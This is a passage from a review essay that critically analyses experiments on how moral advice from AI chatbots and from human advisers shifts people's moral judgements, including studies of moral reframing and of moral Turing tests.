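| Egoistic | 50% | 47% |

Both kinds of advice therefore changed people's choices, and an AI could make people more selfish as well as more generous. The effect of altruistic AI advice is the least certain, because it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062) when Wolff removed people who had taken part in both halves of the study.

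In Wolff's study, people facing dilemmas about strangers followed altruistic advice more readily when it came from humans than when it came from an AI. The source made no difference in dilemmas about friends and family. Wolff had expected people to prefer human advice only in dilemmas about someone close to them. Participants were told that the human advice reflected what most people had answered in a survey, so they may have been responding to the majority's opinion rather than to the fact that humans held it.

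The other study with a no-advice group had 1,168 participants, mostly students. It used classic dilemmas about matters such as sacrifice and cheating on taxes, plus some problems with no moral content, such as whether to take a train or a bus. Deontological advice from an AI raised the share of deontological choices from about 42% to 56%, and the same advice from a human expert raised it to about 57%. Utilitarian advice made no detectable difference, whether it came from the AI or the expert.

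This is hard to reconcile with the bridge experiment, in which 63% approved of pushing a man to his death after ChatGPT argued for it. Wolff suggests that giving reasons for a sacrifice draws attention to the harm and puts people off, but ChatGPT's advice in the bridge experiment also came with reasons. The wording may partly explain the difference, because Wolff phrased the advice as tentative suggestions. Wolff's adviser also gave each participant utilitarian advice on some dilemmas and deontological advice on others, and an adviser who changes principles may be less convincing. It could also matter that Wolff's study did not exclude participants for misremembering the advice. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other.

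### When advisers disagree, and when people have already decided

Most people who consult a chatbot can also ask a friend, and the two may disagree. In Wolff's third study, 361 people each judged two sacrificial and two everyday dilemmas after reading advice from both an AI and a human, who was shown with a photograph. The advisers sometimes disagreed, which forced people to choose between them and should have revealed any hidden preference for human moral advice.

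Across the four dilemmas, people sided with the AI about as often as with the human (361 decisions against 352). They tended to side with whichever adviser they rated as more helpful. This doesn't show that helpfulness persuaded them, since they may have rated advice as helpful because it supported their decision.

People may also have made up their minds before they ask for advice. In the fourth study, about 360 participants chose an option, read advice and then answered again on a slider. When the advice opposed their first choice, participants switched sides in 85 of 569 decisions (15%). AI and human advice had similar effects.

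| First choice | Opposing advice | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man off the footbridge | Don't push | 10 of 31 (32%) |
| Don't push | Push | 5 of 103 (5%) |
| Egoistic option, everyday dilemmas | Altruistic | 31 of 105 (30%) |
| Altruistic option, everyday dilemmas | Egoistic | 20 of 187 (11%) |

Wolff reads this as a sign that advice works better when it supports accepted moral norms. But in each of these cases the group that changed sides most often had started in the minority, and its members may have switched because they were less sure of their choice to begin with. Many participants who didn't change sides still moved the slider somewhat towards the advice.

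The footbridge figures also suggest that advice has more influence when people read it before making up their minds. Only 5% of those who had already refused to push changed their minds, whereas in the 2023 experiment, where people read the advice first, most of those advised to push approved of pushing. The samples and the advice differed, so the comparison is rough. But if the office worker has already decided to keep quiet about the expenses, a chatbot may influence her much less than if she is still undecided.

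### Is advice a mental shortcut?

Wolff attributes these results to people using moral advice as a heuristic, a mental shortcut that saves them the effort of weighing the options. This would explain why the source of the advice usually makes little difference, as would Krügel and colleagues' view that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

However, people who judged the advice on the merits of its arguments would also treat the two sources alike, because the AI and the human gave the same arguments. Landes and colleagues interpreted their first study this way, as a sign that people respond to the advice and not to the adviser. The lack of a source effect therefore doesn't show whether people are saving effort or weighing reasons.

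If advice acts as a shortcut, it should also make decisions feel easier, but Wolff's evidence for this is weak. In the study of 20 everyday dilemmas, people who received advice found their decisions no easier than people who received none, and were no more certain of them. In the study of classic dilemmas, advice made no overall difference to how easy people found the decision. For the hardest dilemmas, the dissertation's results section reports that advice made decisions feel harder, but its discussion section says that advice made them feel easier.

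The failure of utilitarian advice also counts against the idea that people simply take the first recommendation to save effort, because they should then have followed utilitarian advice too. They seem at least to check whether a recommendation is morally acceptable before they adopt it. A more direct test would be to put some participants under time pressure or give them a distracting task, and see whether they follow advice more often. Wolff proposes such experiments but did not run them.

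### How large is the effect?

The experiments are easier to compare if we convert their results into the share of judgements that matched the advice. When half the participants receive advice on each side, people who ignore it still match it 50% of the time by chance. In the bridge case, 63% of participants whom ChatGPT advised to push matched its advice, as did 75% of those advised not to, an average of 69%.

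| Experiment | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues, bridge case (2023) | 69% | 78% |
| Krügel and colleagues, bridge case repeated, with reasons | 72% | 79% |
| Wolff, classic dilemmas | 55% | 54% |
| Wolff, everyday dilemmas about friends and family | 59% | 57% |
| Wolff, everyday dilemmas about strangers | 56% | 58% |

The bridge results are outliers. Across Wolff's 28 other dilemmas, AI advice raised the match rate only 5 to 9 points above chance, equivalent to a difference of roughly 10 to 18 points between groups that receive opposite advice. Judgements about the bridge case may be unusually easy to influence, and Krügel and colleagues chose it for their follow-up because its effect had been so strong. In both experiments, they also excluded everyone who misremembered the advice or its source. Wolff excluded people on similar grounds in a study with two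 advisers, where the match rate was again higher, at 61% to 68% when the advisers agreed. The exclusions could explain that higher rate, but so could hearing the same advice twice.

For ordinary moral problems, the smaller figures are therefore the better guide. If they are right, most people who receive a verdict from an AI would have reached the same judgement without it, and perhaps one in ten changes sides because of it. That is still a substantial effect for a few sentences of text, especially when one model advises millions of people.

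These experiments also leave open why participants' verdicts changed. Nearly all gave participants both a recommendation and reasons for it, so the results can't separate deference from agreement with the reasons. Krügel and colleagues' follow-up and Landes and colleagues' third study kept the recommendation fixed and varied the reasons.

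## Does a moral justification persuade more than a bare recommendation?

Most people would expect reasons to make advice more persuasive. Unlike "Yes, report him", the reply about fairness gives the office worker an argument that she can examine and repeat to her sister. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* argues that advice with plenty of moral justification can seem especially compelling because moral ideas such as "stealing is bad" feel more like facts than opinions.

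Three experiments bear on this expectation, and their results conflict. In two of them, a bare verdict influenced people about as much as one with reasons. In the third, adding a sentence or two of ethical reasoning seemed to make an AI's answers much more influential, but a problem with the scoring makes that result uncertain. Reasons probably add less influence than most people would guess, but these experiments can't show that they add none.

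### The footbridge case without the arguments

For their follow-up experiment, Krügel and colleagues returned to the footbridge case. Some participants read advice with its arguments, and others read only the verdict. As in the first experiment, the researchers also varied the side that the advice took and its named source, which made eight groups, with 1,269 participants in all. When ChatGPT was the named source, these were the shares who approved of pushing the man:

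| Advice from ChatGPT | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With arguments | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Verdict only | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The difference in the first row would be the larger one if the arguments had helped. It is 11 points smaller, but chance could easily produce that gap with groups averaging at most about 160 people. The arguments could plausibly have done anything from weakening the advice by 25 points to strengthening it by about 3. The moral adviser's arguments also made little difference, so a large benefit from arguments is unlikely, at least in this dilemma.

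Excluding people who misremembered the advice could have hidden a modest benefit of arguments. Suppose that arguments raise agreement with the advice from 60% to 65% and also make the advice easier to remember. Everyone who agrees passes the memory check. Among those who disagree, three-quarters pass if they read arguments, but only half pass if they read a bare verdict. After the exclusions, agreement would be about 71% among those who read arguments and 75% among those who read a bare verdict.

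| Invented example | Agree and pass | Disagree and pass | Agreement among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, with arguments | 65 | 26 | 71% |
| 100 people, verdict only | 60 | 20 | 75% |

The arguments would have persuaded five more people in every hundred, yet the bare recommendation would look more persuasive. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the 11-point gap as a sign that arguments make advice less persuasive.

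Giving reasons for a sacrifice might backfire if, as Wolff suggests, the reasons put people off by drawing attention to the harm. Wolff did not test the same advice with and without reasons, and the footbridge results only partly fit the suggestion. When the advice was to push, approval of pushing was lower with arguments than without them (70% vs 77%), which fits. But arguments against pushing also draw attention to the harm, so they should have lowered approval too, and approval was slightly higher with them than without them (27% vs 23%).

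### Deciding first and finding reasons later

Krügel and colleagues think advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma, which would explain why the arguments added so little. A participant who only wants to escape the dilemma can use a bare recommendation just as well as a reasoned one, and can find reasons for it afterwards.

Psychologists call this last step rationalisation after the fact. A person reaches a judgement for one reason, then constructs a different justification and sincerely believes it was her reason. The office worker might read "Yes, report him", feel relieved that the question is settled, and decide to do it. When her sister asks why, she talks about the shared budget, which the chatbot never mentioned and she hadn't thought of until then. The budget may be a good argument for reporting him, but it isn't what changed her mind.

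People's ratings of advice can mislead in the same way. Someone who has already accepted a verdict has a motive to find it plausible, so a high rating may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. In the follow-up experiment, participants rated identical text as more plausible when they thought ChatGPT had written it. Yet ChatGPT had no more influence than the moral adviser, and seemed to have less when the advice included arguments. If plausibility persuaded people, ChatGPT should have had more influence.

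Rationalisation doesn't explain this finding either, since people were not more likely to follow ChatGPT's advice and then need to justify doing so. Perhaps they expected less from a chatbot than from a moral adviser, and so judged the same text by a lower standard.

The escape explanation is still a conjecture, and Krügel and colleagues seem to have become more careful about their claims. In the title of their first version, ChatGPT's advice "drives" moral judgements, while in the published version, *Justification optional* (2026), it "can still influence" them and only "might offer" an easy way out.

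### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The third study by Landes and colleagues used everyday choices and came closer to a real exchange with a chatbot. The researchers analysed answers from 663 people in the UK, who went through these steps:

1. They judged a dilemma about selling a laptop to an uncle or one about a used car, along with five others included as filler. They answered on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the generous one).
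2. They tried out "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o with instructions to be useful. They asked it about two problems of their own choosing and then read its advice on one of the filler dilemmas.
3. They saw the laptop or used-car dilemma again, now with advice to take the selfish option, and gave a second answer.

The researchers generated three versions of the final advice beforehand and showed each participant one. They added a neutral summary of the dilemma to the version without reasons to keep the lengths similar.

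| Version | Advice about the laptop | Average change in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | The extra $100 would be useful, and the uncle would probably understand | About 10 points more selfish |
| No reasons | A recommendation to sell for more money, then a summary of the situation | 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons | Laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200 | 7 points more generous |

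The average shift was 6.9 points in the group given no reasons and about 10 points in the group given good reasons. The second figure is calculated from the first and from the average of 8.4 points that Landes and colleagues report for the two groups combined. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that good reasons were no more persuasive than none.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. From the reported statistics, the true benefit of good reasons could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 7 points, and a 7-point benefit would double the effect of the bare verdict. Landes and colleagues chose a sample size that would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between groups' final answers. That is about 9 points on this slider, which is more than the total shift produced by the bare verdict.

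The study also had no group that answered twice without advice. First answers leaned towards generosity, at about 25 on the slider, and people who answer again may drift back towards the middle. Such drift should affect all three groups alike, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between them. But it could account for part of the 7-point shift in the group that received a recommendation without reasons, in which case the recommendation itself had a smaller effect than 7 points.

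The absurd version, which also claimed that alien observers reward shrewd sellers and that squirrels tell fortunes, had a much clearer effect. People who read it ended up further from its recommendation than they had started. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it, but the difference of about 14 points from the group given no reasons is far too large to be due to chance. This suggests that people read the reasons at least closely enough to notice that they were absurd.

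Landes and colleagues suggest that people apply a test of "seems good enough", following a recommendation unless something about it looks wrong, much as a person might glance over a chatbot's computer code before running it. The absurd version can't show how demanding this test is. A real chatbot is more likely to give a weak but sensible reason, such as that the uncle can easily afford another laptop. Nobody in the study read advice of that kind, so it is unclear whether people would have noticed the weakness.

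Participants' reports about themselves also differed from their behaviour. Those who read good reasons rated the justification as better than those who read none did, and were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink their answer, but their answers had not moved detectably further. Participants also largely denied that AdviceAI's recommendation was in itself a reason to change their minds, even though their answers had clearly shifted after a recommendation with no argument.

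### The spoken adviser in Moscow

The experiment by Venerina and colleagues, at a bank's neuroscience laboratory in Moscow, suggests the opposite. Participants judged 18 dilemmas, mostly variations on the trolley problem, after hearing either six actors or a supposed AI, which was really a hidden assistant playing recordings. When the AI gave reasons, they appealed to an ethical principle such as minimising harm.

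Venerina and colleagues measured conformity with a deviation index. Participants rated actions from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 5 ("absolutely necessary"), and the index is the average distance between these ratings and a set of "predicted" answers. The researchers treat a lower score as a sign of more conformity.

| Source of the answers | Average deviation |
|---|---|
| AI, verdict only | 1.56 |
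| AI with reasons | 1.23 |
| Six actors | 1.12 |

The score for the AI without reasons was significantly higher than both the score for the AI with reasons (*d* = 0.80, p = 0.001) and the actors' score (*d* = 0.83, p = 0.001). The AI with reasons and the actors did not differ significantly (*d* = 0.22, p = 0.604). One sentence in the paper wrongly attaches 0.83 to this last comparison, but the paper's table of comparisons shows where it belongs.

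Each group had only about 40 people, so this is weak evidence that the AI that gave reasons was as influential as the actors. The actors' true advantage could plausibly be as large as the whole apparent benefit of giving reasons.

A more serious problem is that the "predicted" answers come from the control group, whose views the AI's answers were designed to oppose. Suppose that the controls rate an action 4 and the AI's answer amounts to a 1:

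| Participant's rating | Distance from the controls' 4 | Distance from the AI's 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (follows the AI) | 2 | 1 |
| 4 (ignores the AI) | 0 | 3 |

A small distance indicates conformity only if the researchers measured it from the AI's answer. They may have done so, using the control group only to work out which answers would be unusual. The results from the actors' group give some support to this reading. People in that group often agreed with the actors aloud while writing down something else, so it makes sense that they would score as the most conformist.

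That only helps if the index was based on spoken answers, and Venerina and colleagues do not say whether it was. If they scored the written answers by how far they were from the control group's, the result would reverse, and the bare verdicts would have influenced people most.

Interviews with 57 participants fit the researchers' own interpretation better. People who had heard only verdicts tended to dismiss the AI when it disagreed with them. One called it "simply a soulless machine", and another assumed it "has not been fully trained yet". People who had heard reasons were more respectful. One recalled that the AI had "put forward arguments about moral and ethical norms" and agreed with them. The researchers offered these remarks as illustrations and did not analyse them systematically.

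### Why the results might differ

If the Moscow result is sound, the interviews suggest one explanation for the disagreement. People may take a strange verdict for an error unless they hear a reason that shows how it could make sense. Reasons would then matter most when advice goes against what a person already thinks. If the office worker is sure that decent people don't inform on their friends, she might dismiss a bare "Yes, report him" as the reply of a machine that doesn't understand friendship. Adding a sentence about fairness could prevent that.

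The footbridge case is hard to reconcile with this. Most people in earlier research opposed pushing the man, yet 77% of those who read a bare recommendation to push him approved. It may matter that these participants read only one piece of advice, while those in Moscow heard 18 verdicts, 12 of them unusual. Hearing many strange answers could convince people that the AI was faulty. However, in another of Landes and colleagues' experiments, absurd answers earlier in the session did not detectably reduce the influence of later advice.

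The Moscow paper is also unclear about whether its AI argued for deontological or utilitarian decisions. It describes the scripted answers as deontological, but one sample justification supports the option that "preserves more lives", and the discussion section concludes that the reasons moved people towards utilitarian decisions. This makes it hard to compare the advice with what participants would have thought on their own.

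Speech may also have made a difference. The participants in Moscow heard the advice and then had to answer aloud, whereas those in the other two experiments read it and could go back to it. The spoken reasons also made each of the AI's turns longer, so the extra influence could have come from hearing it talk for longer. Landes and colleagues avoided this problem by padding the version without reasons. Nobody has compared spoken and written moral advice while keeping the content the same.

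In the footbridge case, the bare verdict may have persuaded everyone who could be persuaded, leaving nothing for reasons to add. Whichever side the verdict took, 77% of people agreed with it, and the rest may have been immovable. Such a ceiling effect can't explain the laptop and used-car results. Participants who read sensible advice or no reasons still averaged about 17 on the generous side of the slider, so good reasons had plenty of room to move them further.

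Chance may explain much of the conflict. In an experiment as small as the one in Moscow, an effect has to look large to reach statistical significance, so a significant result tends to overestimate the true effect. The experiment measured a *d* of 0.80, but the true value could plausibly be as low as about 0.35. The laptop and used-car study could have missed a benefit of several points on its slider. Both results could therefore have occurred if reasons help a little in everyday cases.

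### What the missing difference shows about deference

Landes and colleagues interpret their result as deference. It fits that reading, but it would also fit several other ways of responding to advice.

A verdict can remind people of reasons they already have. Readers of the footbridge case already know that pushing the man would save five lives, and readers of the laptop case know that the online sale would bring in another $100. The padded version even repeated the two prices. A participant who read "sell the laptop for more money" may have given the extra $100 more weight and changed her answer for that reason, even though the adviser never gave her a reason.

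People may also have weighed the stated reasons and found nothing new in them. The reason given for selling online was that the extra money would be useful, which nearly everyone would already know. A better test would give people a good reason that they were unlikely to think of themselves. In the expenses case, a chatbot might point out that keeping quiet would put the office worker in an awkward position if she ever had to approve her colleague's claims. If reasons like that also made the advice no more persuasive, there would be stronger evidence that people were deferring to it.

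A demand effect would produce the same pattern, because participants can tell which answer the researchers seem to favour as easily from a bare verdict as from a reasoned one. This is less of a worry in the study by Landes and colleagues, who told participants they were helping to test AdviceAI, than in an experiment that shows participants one dilemma and one piece of advice.

Even if giving reasons clearly made advice more persuasive, that would not prove that people had thought the reasons through. Psychologists distinguish between being persuaded by the content of a message and being persuaded by surface cues, such as the apparent expertise of its source. Landes and colleagues point out that reasons can themselves act as such a cue, if people defer to advice because it looks well argued. Something like this may have happened in Moscow, where one participant who had heard the AI's reasons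 supposed that it "probably has all these moral norms uploaded into him", and another agreed that it knew more about morality than they did. Talk of ethical principles may have made the AI seem like an authority to them, and so made them more willing to defer.

An experiment could distinguish deferring to the adviser from accepting its reason more directly by telling people, after they have followed the advice, that the adviser had picked its verdict at random. People who had deferred should tend to return to their earlier view, because they would have lost their basis for the judgement, while those who had accepted a reason would still have that reason. None of these three experiments did this.

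The response to absurd advice shows that people don't follow a chatbot whatever it tells them. Reasoned and bare advice had similar effects, but this doesn't establish that people ignore the chatbot's reasons. Those reasons might also help people judge whether the adviser shares their values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines that possibility by separating agreement with an adviser's decision from agreement with its reasons.

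## Does it matter which values the advice appeals to?

Suppose the office worker cares more about loyalty than fairness. The fairness reply and the loyalty reply both recommend reporting her colleague, but we might expect the loyalty reply to influence her more because it appeals to the value she holds more strongly. Research on political persuasion between humans gives this some support. Experiments with language models have given it less, and hardly anyone has tested it on personal moral advice.

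### Arguing from the listener's values

Moral reframing means appealing to values people already hold to argue for a position they would normally reject. In *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer (2019) reviewed about a decade of research on the technique, including several of their own experiments.

Much of this research uses moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (the protection of what is pure or sacred). In surveys, American liberals endorse care and fairness more strongly than conservatives do, while conservatives endorse the other three more strongly. Advocates on each side tend to argue from their own values, which often leaves their opponents unmoved or offended. In the experiments below, people were more receptive to an argument reframed to appeal to their values than to the usual one.

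| Position | Audience | Usual argument | Reframed argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment | Conservatives | Environmental damage is dangerous (care) | Pollution is dirty and disgusting (sanctity) |
| Spend money on the military | Liberals | The military demonstrates American patriotism and power (loyalty, authority) | The military helps to overcome inequality and discrimination (fairness) |
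| Do not support Donald Trump | Conservatives | He discriminates against minorities (fairness) | He dodged the draft during the Vietnam War (loyalty) |

These comparisons change more than the value each argument appeals to. Dodging the draft and discriminating against minorities are different accusations, and a conservative might find one of them more believable or more serious. The liberals who read about the military may have learned something about what it does for poor recruits. So the experiments show that a well-chosen argument works better than a badly chosen one, but they don't show that moral wording makes the difference when the facts stay the same.

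Feinberg and Willer give several reasons why reframing might work. The main one is that people find it hard to dismiss an argument that fits their convictions. A familiar value may also make a message easier to follow and suggest that the speaker belongs to the listener's group. In one study of environmental appeals, conservatives were persuaded largely because the message seemed to come from a fellow conservative. A chatbot that appeals to loyalty is less likely to be seen as a member of the office worker's team, so it may lose some of this advantage.

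Some studies have found inconsistent effects. Feinberg and Willer suggest that the messages in those studies may not have connected the position strongly enough to the audience's values. That may be right, but it is an explanation after the fact, and if researchers can blame every failure on a weak message, no result could count against the technique. To test the explanation, they would need to measure how well each message fits its audience's values before they test whether it persuades.

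Moral language can also affect how firmly people hold a view. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?*, Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues compared moral arguments about new technologies with economic ones. The two kinds of argument were equally persuasive, but the moral ones could make people more resistant to compromise. If the same happens with personal advice, an appeal to fairness might persuade the office worker no better than a warning about her job, but it might make her less willing to give her colleague a week to repay the money.

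### When a language model does the reframing

Moral reframing was a poor strategy in the largest test of its use by language models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it with one of 19 models and rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as it could, while others told it to use moral reframing, to tell stories or to present facts and evidence.

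Compared with a control group, the simple instruction, which gave the model no advice about how to persuade, shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the instruction to use facts shifted them by 10.6. Telling the model to appeal to people's values (moral reframing) shifted opinions significantly less than the simple instruction did.

One likely reason is that appeals to values took the place of facts. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. A larger share of its claims were also false. Because the conversations differed in how much information they contained, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moral wording.

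The result may also not carry over well to personal advice. A well-informed chatbot can teach someone a lot about transport policy, but the office worker already knows more about her colleague than the chatbot does. Because the chatbot has fewer new facts to offer her, how it describes the facts she already knows could matter more.

To appeal to a person's values, a model must also know or guess what they are. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the participants, including their initial opinion, their explanation of it and, in some versions, details such as age and party affiliation. This personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than 1 point. None of the information came from a questionnaire about moral values, so a better-informed model might do better. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites both research in which messages tailored to people's personalities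 or values outperformed generic ones and large studies in which tailoring added little.

A persuader can also try to change what someone values. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an experiment in which human persuaders and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, each tried to get people to choose a particular proposal. The researchers estimated people's real values from a survey. o3 succeeded more often than the human persuaders, but its success rate alone doesn't show whether it gave people information relevant to the values they already had or persuaded them to care about something else.

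### Choosing an adviser who shares your reasons

In the experiment closest to the office worker's situation, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park and colleagues gave people advice on everyday dilemmas and varied the values it appealed to. They first measured the values of 121 people in the US and the UK, who read 21 short descriptions of people with particular values and rated how similar each person was to themselves.

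Participants then read eight dilemmas. Four set concern for other people against personal achievement, and four set independence against conformity or security, as when someone considers leaving a stable job for an art residency. For each dilemma, the researchers assumed that each participant favoured the option associated with their higher-scoring value.

Three chatbots, identified only by colour, gave advice on every dilemma. The table shows what they recommended to someone who valued kindness above achievement and had to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. Participants also chose which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar problem, and the last column gives each chatbot's share of those choices across all eight dilemmas.

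| What the adviser shared with the participant | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about Maya | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Turning up shows competence and strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home and prepare | Caring for Maya includes not overextending yourself, so that the friendship lasts | 40% |

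Participants most often chose the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. It led the adviser that shared both by about 8 points and the adviser that shared only the decision by about 10 points, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice to show them an alternative, as long as it starts from something they care about.

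A simpler possible explanation is that people prefer advisers who agree with them. The researchers inferred each participant's favoured option from the questionnaire, but someone who values kindness highly may still want to stay at home and prepare. Suppose these inferences were right 60% of the time, and people chose any adviser that agreed with them, whatever its reasons. The two advisers that recommended the predicted option would get 30% each, and the only adviser that recommended the other option would get 40%. These figures are almost identical to the real ones.

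The first two advisers provide a cleaner comparison because they recommended the same decision and differed only in the values behind it. Participants chose them about equally often. The adviser that shared their values was ahead by 1.9 points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points in its favour to 4 points against it. So there is little sign here that people care whether an adviser appeals to their own values when the recommendation is the same.

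The researchers could have made a second comparison of this kind if they had included a fourth adviser, who recommended the opposite decision for reasons the participant didn't share. They had written replies for this adviser but showed each participant only three of the four advisers. Asking participants for their own decision before showing them any advice would also have helped.

In the last part of the study, participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would recommend. They could consult an adviser or let it act for them on six tasks, such as answering an apology, dividing a charity donation or screening job candidates. They could also let an adviser draft replies to five friends who wanted advice. This time, they could refuse all three advisers.

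| Role | Refused every adviser |
|---|---|
| Consult it | 12% |
| Let it draft a message for review | 27% |
| Let it act | 38% |

The rise from 12% to 38% is the most informative comparison because consulting and acting involved the same six tasks. People who showed a stronger preference for one value over another on the questionnaire were more likely to refuse an adviser for consulting and drafting. This finding is exploratory, so it needs confirmation.

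People who did pick an adviser no longer preferred the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite choice. That adviser fell by about 13 points relative to the one that agreed with them on both, and no adviser had a reliable lead in the new tasks. Park and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to an adviser's decisions when it might act for them. But the simpler explanation also predicts this change, because participants could no longer see which adviser recommended what they wanted.

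The study measured which adviser people chose, not whether the advice changed their minds. Someone might choose the adviser that disagrees with her, read its argument and still go to the party.

### Advice that sounds utilitarian

Whatever their own values, people may distrust an adviser for using some kinds of moral reasoning. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK judged either human or AI advisers. Each participant saw some advisers recommend sacrificing one person to save several and others advise against it. In some dilemmas the death was a means of saving the others, as in the footbridge case, and in others it was a side effect, as in the switch case.

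Across the studies, people trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and they were particularly wary of advisers of either kind who gave utilitarian advice. They also expected an AI to make utilitarian decisions. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision thought they were more likely to disagree in future with the AI than with a human adviser. This suggests that people judge an adviser partly by what its advice leads them to expect from it in future.

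Earlier research found similar distrust of people who endorse utilitarian sacrifices, including in a study across 22 countries. One explanation is that people look for friends and partners who will respect their obligations to them. Somebody who would push a stranger off a bridge to save several others might also abandon a friend if doing so helped more people. Another explanation is that people find utilitarians harder to predict than people who follow simple rules.

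Whether the expectation about AI is correct depends on the model. Pfeffer and colleagues found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. They also cite studies in which people found utilitarian choices more acceptable from a robot than from a human. People may therefore tolerate a machine that makes utilitarian choices and still not want its moral advice.

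Myers and Everett mainly measured trust, so their results don't show that utilitarian advice has less influence. Other studies conflict on that point. Utilitarian advice made no detectable difference in Wolff's study of classic dilemmas, but most people followed it in Krügel and colleagues' footbridge experiment.

People can also accept a utilitarian reason without trusting the machine that gives it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military decisions, one participant complained that the robot adviser "only sees the end goal". Others followed its advice but gave their own reasons, for example that fewer deaths were better, rather than crediting the robot.

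### The moral Turing test

A moral Turing test examines whether people can tell a machine's moral judgements from a human's. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from humans and from two early OpenAI models in the GPT-3.5 family. The scenarios included impersonal dilemmas such as the switch case, personal ones such as the footbridge case, and problems with no moral content. Each answer was a yes or no with a written justification. Another 230 people guessed who had written the answers and said whether they agreed with them.

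Raters identified the source correctly 64% of the time for the older model's set of answers and 71% for the newer model's, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to agree more with humans on problems with no moral content and more with the AI on personal dilemmas, though the preference for the AI was clear only for the newer model.

The researchers trained a statistical model to find which words in the text predicted raters' agreement. Words about costs and benefits, such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", predicted disagreement. "Murder" predicted agreement, and often appeared in statements saying, for example, that murdering innocent people is always wrong.

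This fits Myers and Everett's results, but it doesn't show that the wording put people off. An answer that mentions saving lives usually supports the sacrifice, while one that mentions murder usually opposes it. Raters may have rejected the verdict and paid little attention to the wording. The cost-benefit words were also common in answers to personal dilemmas, where people are already least willing to approve of the sacrifice. An experiment would need to give the same verdict on the same dilemma in both kinds of language to separate these effects.

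Raters also agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of who had written them. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. However, the raters judged the source themselves, so their disagreement could have affected that judgement. For example, someone who disagrees with a cold-blooded argument for killing a patient may decide that a machine must have written it. Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues instead chose at random whether to tell participants that advice came from an AI or a human. The label made little or no detectable difference to the advice's influence, which suggests that at least part of the pattern in the Turing test comes from people attributing answers they dislike to machines.

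The researchers then used another model to shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors. Raters found these answers harder to identify as AI-written, and no longer preferred the AI's answers on personal dilemmas. They still agreed less with answers they thought an AI had written.

Style can also affect how moral an answer seems. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues asked American adults to compare ten pairs of moral explanations, with one in each pair written by undergraduates and the other by ChatGPT. Participants at first assumed that humans had written them all, and they tended to rate ChatGPT's higher on qualities such as intelligence and morality. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this advantage to style. If that is right, researchers comparing appeals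 to different moral values must also make sure the versions are equally well written.

### Picking up an adviser's moral vocabulary

Moral language could change the terms in which people discuss a problem without changing their verdicts. The long conversations described in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that this happens, since many users adopted the AI's moral language. Two experiments provide better-controlled evidence, but neither shows a large or lasting change.

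In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2026), 217 university students discussed how to program a self-driving car that must sometimes choose between its passenger and pedestrians. Some students talked in groups of three. Others talked in pairs with a third member who was really GPT-5, instructed to be either supportive (encouraging agreement) or contrarian (questioning people's assumptions). Most students did not realise they were talking to an AI.

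The researchers used a dictionary of moral terms to count moral words in the students' own messages. Care-related words made up 8.25% of the words students wrote in groups with the contrarian AI, compared with 7.84% in all-human groups and 7.25% in groups with the supportive AI. The contrarian AI's effect was small. Students averaged about 14 words per message, so those in groups with the contrarian AI used one more care-related word in every 17 or 18 messages than those in all-human groups.

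Jin and colleagues describe this as a modest broadening of moral language, partly because students with a contrarian teammate also connected their arguments to a wider range of values. The word counts alone are weak evidence for that description. Care was already by far the most common moral concern, so using more care words doesn't by itself show variety, and the counts for the other values barely changed. The type of group also had no significant overall effect on moral language.

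The supportive AI had a clearer effect on how students argued. Students in groups with this AI gave reasons or acknowledged limits for 86% of their claims, compared with 76% in all-human groups. But students' final decisions depended mainly on what they had thought before the discussion, not on which kind of group they were in.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who had consulted a language model reused its words and ideas when they wrote their own advice. Their advice did not become detectably more alike, apparently because they had asked different questions and received different replies. Their values shifted towards personal concerns while they used the model, but this shift had receded by the next task. Repeating a phrase soon after reading it is weak evidence of a changed outlook. The office worker might tell her sister about "healthy boundaries" that evening because the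 phrase is fresh in her mind, and never use it again.

### How to test the wording alone

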